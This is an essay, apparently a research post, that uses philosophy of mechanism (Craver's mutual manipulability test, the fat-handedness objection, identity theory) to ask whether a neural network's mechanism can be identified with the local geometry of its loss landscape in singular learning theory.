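The same form of argument works in both directions against identifying mechanisms with germs. In one direction, the premise is that some networks have the same mechanism but different kinds of germ. For example, a Turing machine's code can give different values of λ on two simulators, yet the mechanism is the same if we think of it as the machine's rules. We can respond by narrowing the kind of mechanism, and say that "this rule, run on this simulator" is one kind of germ, just as human pain is one kind of brain state. But then we can no longer compare the germs of two different architectures to support the claim that they learned the same mechanism.

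The argument in the other direction has the premise that some networks have the same kind of germ but different mechanisms. For example, in f(x) = bax with a target of zero, the signal can stop before the hidden unit (a = 0) or after it (b = 0), and the germs match. Restricting the kind to one architecture, dataset and loss doesn't help, because the two cases already share all three. A defender of the identity would have to count these as one mechanism, but as two once the network has a second output, because the germs then differ.

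Critics of the identity theory can use pain to argue in only one of these directions. Most of them accept that mental states supervene on physical ones, so they don't expect to find one complete physical state that realizes two different mental states. The identity of mechanism and germ is therefore harder to defend than the identity of pain and a brain state.

### Changing the parts and changing the whole

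Philosophers of mechanism have mostly asked instead how to tell whether a part of a system belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs if changing what it does can change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does.

His later work uses the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away from a touch on the head. In the bottom-up experiments, disabling a certain sensory neuron should prevent this response, and stimulating the neuron directly should make the worm reverse without a touch. In the top-down experiment, researchers touch the worm's head and record whether the neuron fires as the worm reverses.

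Loss geometry covers only the bottom-up half. It describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs, as scored by the loss. It does not describe how a hidden unit responds when the input changes. The two settings of f(x) = bax illustrate this omission.

| Test | Signal blocked early (a = 0, b = 1) | Signal blocked late (a = 1, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input: does the hidden unit change? | No | Yes |
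| Force the hidden unit to a new value: does the output change? | Yes | No |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Together, the two experiments distinguish two settings that λ cannot. The hidden unit fails at least one test in each setting, which makes sense because neither network carries any signal from input to output.

The experiments can also miss parts of a mechanism. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the axle between the pedals. Pedalling can't move the bicycle without it, so it is part of how the bicycle works. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, so a top-down experiment won't detect it. The weights of a trained network likewise stay fixed while the network runs, so a test for parts that respond to the input will find hidden units but never weights. Loss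 geometry finds weights directly and hidden units only through the weights around them.

Experiments on one part at a time can also miss redundant parts, which the germ can detect. Removing one of a person's two kidneys usually makes no difference to the concentration of the blood, because the other takes over. Suppose a part fails with small probability w₁, its backup fails with small probability w₂, and the answer is wrong only if both fail. Murfet and Troiani's polynomial averages the squared probability of a wrong answer, so the loss behaves like w₁²w₂². Varying either probability while the other is zero has no effect on the loss, but their product appears in the germ.

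### The fat-handedness objection

The top-down half of Craver's test ran into a serious objection. Craver had borrowed James Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention, which changes one thing and affects a second thing only by way of the first. In 2016, Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that no ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its parts is possible:

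1. The behaviour of the whole supervenes on the behaviour of its parts, so nothing can change the whole without changing some part.
2. A whole and its parts are not cause and effect.
3. Therefore anything that changes the whole must also change some part by a route that does not go through the whole.
4. An ideal intervention cannot do that.

The Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched, illustrates the problem with requiring ideal top-down interventions. Its leaves fold because certain cells release potassium and lose pressure. A touch causes both the folding and the release, rather than causing the release by way of the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter call such an intervention fat-handed, which means it is not ideal. If belonging to a mechanism required an ideal top-down intervention, nothing would belong to any mechanism.

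Their remedy is to use fat-handedness as evidence. If every cause of the folding that anyone finds also changes something in the cells, the best explanation is that the processes in the cells make up the folding. The inference is inductive, so a single cause that changed the folding without changing anything in the cells would refute the conclusion.

Craver and colleagues responded in 2021 by describing a behaviour as a process that leads from an input, such as the touch, to an output, such as the reversal. A top-down experiment then intervenes on the input rather than on the whole. They also require the part's activity to match across experiments. If a touch makes the neuron fire in bursts, for instance, driving it with a steady 80 pulses a second does not show that the bursts matter. A part that passes these tests lies causally between input and output, which they argue is what it means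 to belong to a mechanism.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that this makes belonging to a mechanism an ordinary causal relation, which Craver had set out to avoid. They also construct a case in which a part passes every test but carries no influence from input to output. The input affects the part only under one set of background conditions, the part affects the output only under others, and each experiment happens to be run under conditions where it succeeds. Such tests could mislead in the same way on neural networks, where the rest of the input plays the role of background. A hidden unit might respond only to one kind of question and affect the answers only to another.

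They also point out that touching the worm changes only the input to its behaviour. Changing the behaviour itself, meaning the way outputs depend on inputs, would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. Changing a network's weights is rewiring of this sort. In a fixed architecture, nobody can change the function without changing some weight, so every change to the function is fat-handed. But the weights can change without changing the function wherever the loss landscape has directions along which the function stays the same. Baumgartner and Gebharter describe the same asymmetry for wholes and parts in general. Loss geometry therefore needs no ideal top-down intervention, so their objection does not apply to it, but for the same reason it cannot supply the top-down half of Craver's test.

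### Identity between levels

The fat-handedness argument assumes, as Baumgartner and Casini state explicitly, that the whole's behaviour is distinct from the organised behaviour of its parts. If the leaf's folding is just what its cells do together, a touch has one effect that can be described in two ways, and the worry about a second route is no longer compelling.

*Causation at different levels* (Fazekas and Kertész, 2011) argues that mechanistic explanation needs identities of this kind. The mechanism as a whole must do the same thing its parts do when organised in a particular way. The explanation also needs bridge principles connecting the causal vocabularies of the two levels. The paper concludes that mechanists cannot keep higher levels autonomous any better than traditional reductionists can.

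Many mechanists prefer to claim only constitution, the relation between a whole and the parts that make it up, and Baumgartner and Gebharter report that most regard their framework as metaphysically neutral. Their position may be closer to the identity view than it looks. Craver and colleagues write that the higher-level activity "just is" an organised collection of lower-level activities, which sounds like an identity. They deny only that the whole is identical to any single part, which nobody claims.

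The identity that Fazekas requires is plausible for a neural network, because the network's computing f and its units' jointly computing f seem to be the same process. But this identity doesn't support the claim that mechanism is geometry, because a germ doesn't compute anything. It describes how the loss would change if the weights were different, much as a bridge's stiffness describes how it would bend under a load. The stiffness follows from the arrangement of the girders but is not that arrangement, and two quite different bridges can be equally stiff.

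In 1999, William Bechtel and Robert McCauley offered a more relaxed view of identities, which they called "heuristic identity theory". On this view, scientists propose an identity early, as a working hypothesis, because it tells them where to look next. They don't wait to infer it from correlations they have already collected. If two things are identical, whatever scientists discover about one must be true of the other, so a mismatch shows that the scientists are wrong about something.

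One can adopt an identity between mechanism and geometry as a working hypothesis without believing it. Suppose a network adds modulo 5 by a shared rule with four adjustable differences, and its geometry is the geometry of that rule. Its Hessian should then have rank 4, but the Hessian of Lžičař's ordinary network had rank 100 when all the weights were free to vary. The mismatch is a reason to look more closely at which weight changes to allow, so the hypothesis was worth making even though it failed in its simplest form.

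### Germ equivalence as a test of sameness

A more exact proposal is that two networks have the same mechanism exactly when their germs are equivalent. Two germs are usually called equivalent if a smooth invertible change of coordinates turns one into the other. If the networks have different numbers of weights, the smaller network's germ first needs extra coordinates that don't affect its value. Mathematicians who classify singularities often also allow extra squared terms, but each of these would raise λ by 1/2, so that convention doesn't work here.

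Equivalence under changes of coordinates turns out to be surprisingly strict. Take a network with weights s and t and three outputs, s²x, t²x and cstx, where c is a constant built into the architecture. If the right answers are all zero and the inputs have unit mean square, the excess loss is

K = s⁴ + t⁴ + c²s²t²

No smooth change of coordinates turns the loss for c = 1 into the loss for c = 1.01. Each loss is a polynomial that vanishes on four lines through the origin over the complex numbers. A smooth change of coordinates preserves the cross-ratio of these lines, apart from the effect of reordering them, and the cross-ratio varies with c. If two mechanisms count as the same only when a smooth change of coordinates relates their losses, then changing c by 1% produces a new mechanism, and there are infinitely many mechanisms between c = 1 and c = 1.01.

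Murfet and Troiani use a looser relation. Two functions are comparable near a point if each is at most a constant multiple of the other there. The losses for c = 1 and c = 1.01 never differ by more than 1%, so they are comparable. Comparable functions have the same λ, which is 1/2 for both losses. Treating losses as equivalent when some change of coordinates makes them comparable removes this artificial difference, but other wrong verdicts remain.

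| Pair of networks | Same mechanism? | Germs equivalent under the looser test? |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden units exchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Signal blocked early or late, two outputs | No | No |
| Signal blocked early or late, one output | No | Yes |
| Multiplier and slide rule, one adjustable weight | No | Yes |
| A spare unit idle for two different reasons | Yes, if only working parts count | No |

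Enlarging the family of permitted changes corrects some of these verdicts. In f(x) = bax, suppose a fault can add δ to the hidden value, so that the output is b(ax + δ). If x has mean zero and unit variance, the loss is b²(a² + δ²). Where the signal stops early, b is close to 1, the loss behaves like a² + δ², and λ is 1. Where it stops late, a is close to 1, the loss behaves like b², and λ is 1/2. The two mechanisms now have different germs. Allowing a fault in the stored value distinguishes the multiplier from the slide rule in the same way.

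In effect, the repair adds some of Craver's bottom-up experiments to the geometry, because it lets the activity of a part vary as well as the weights. But deciding which activities to include requires a view about what the parts are. Repairing the spare unit case would mean leaving out the weights of parts that do no work, which requires knowing which parts those are. With enough such knowledge, germ equivalence could become a good test of whether two mechanisms are the same, but it would only summarise what we had already found out about the parts.

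### What explains what

Even without an identity between them, mechanism and geometry can each help explain something about the other. Craver and colleagues start from Wesley Salmon's distinction between two aspects of explanation. An etiological explanation traces something back to its causes, while a constitutive explanation explains it by what is inside it. The worm's neurons and muscles explain how it turns when touched, and evolution and development explain how it came to have them.

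A network's mechanism constitutively explains why the network behaves as it does, and it also explains why some changes to the network are harmless. For example, in Murfet and Troiani's machine for detecting an A in a string, six of the 30 single misreadings can change an answer by themselves, but the second derivatives show curvature in only four directions because two combinations of misreadings cancel.

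To accept the string BA, the machine has to move right past the B and then switch to its accepting state at the A. Misreading "accept" as "reject" can make the answer wrong in one way, and misreading "move right" as "stay" can do so in two. Neither error affects the other five test strings. Raising the probability of "stay" by 0.01 and lowering that of "reject" by 0.02 therefore leaves the chance of a wrong answer the same to first order. This trade-off exists because both instructions are used in the same step of the same task. Misreading "move right" as "move left" similarly trades off one for one against misreading "accept" as "reject".

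However, as Murfet and Troiani note, all these probabilities are zero in an error-free code and cannot go lower, so the trade-offs lead outside the space of possible codes. If the three probabilities can only rise, their effects cannot cancel. With everything else held fixed, they then contribute 3/2 to λ, compared with 1/2 if they could also fall. The mechanism therefore explains the flat directions only if we also specify which changes are possible.

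The geometry can help explain why a Bayesian learner ended up with one mechanism over another that fits the data equally well, since the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower λ. Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior favours programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". "Properly" overstates this, because a program with a low λ can still contain a dormant part that would misbehave on new inputs.

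The mechanism can explain the geometry and the geometry can explain the mechanism without circularity, because the two explanations answer different questions. The mechanism explains why there are flat directions around a given setting. The flat directions explain why, among all the settings that fit, a learner probably ended up near that one. Similarly, the valves in a heart explain why blood flows one way, and the benefit of one-way flow explains why animals with such valves survived.

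Selection explains less about an individual than about a population, as the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1984. Suppose a school class admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the class reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, which depends on that child's teachers and history. The posterior is like the admission rule. It can explain why most samples use a certain mechanism, but the weights of a particular trained network also depend on its starting values and training steps.

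It is uncertain how much of that history the posterior captures. Murfet told Filan about language models with about 3 million parameters that pass through four or five distinct stages in training, most of which are hard to see in the loss curve. This is some evidence that training moves between kinds of solution, as a Bayesian learner should when it receives more data, but the stages could also have other causes. Murfet and Troiani expect that, even for a Bayesian learner, terms smaller than λ log n may matter a good deal when the task is to infer programs.

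In some cases λ does not help explain which mechanism appears. In f(x) = bax, λ is the same whether the signal stops before or after the hidden unit, so only the starting weights explain where gradient training stops it.
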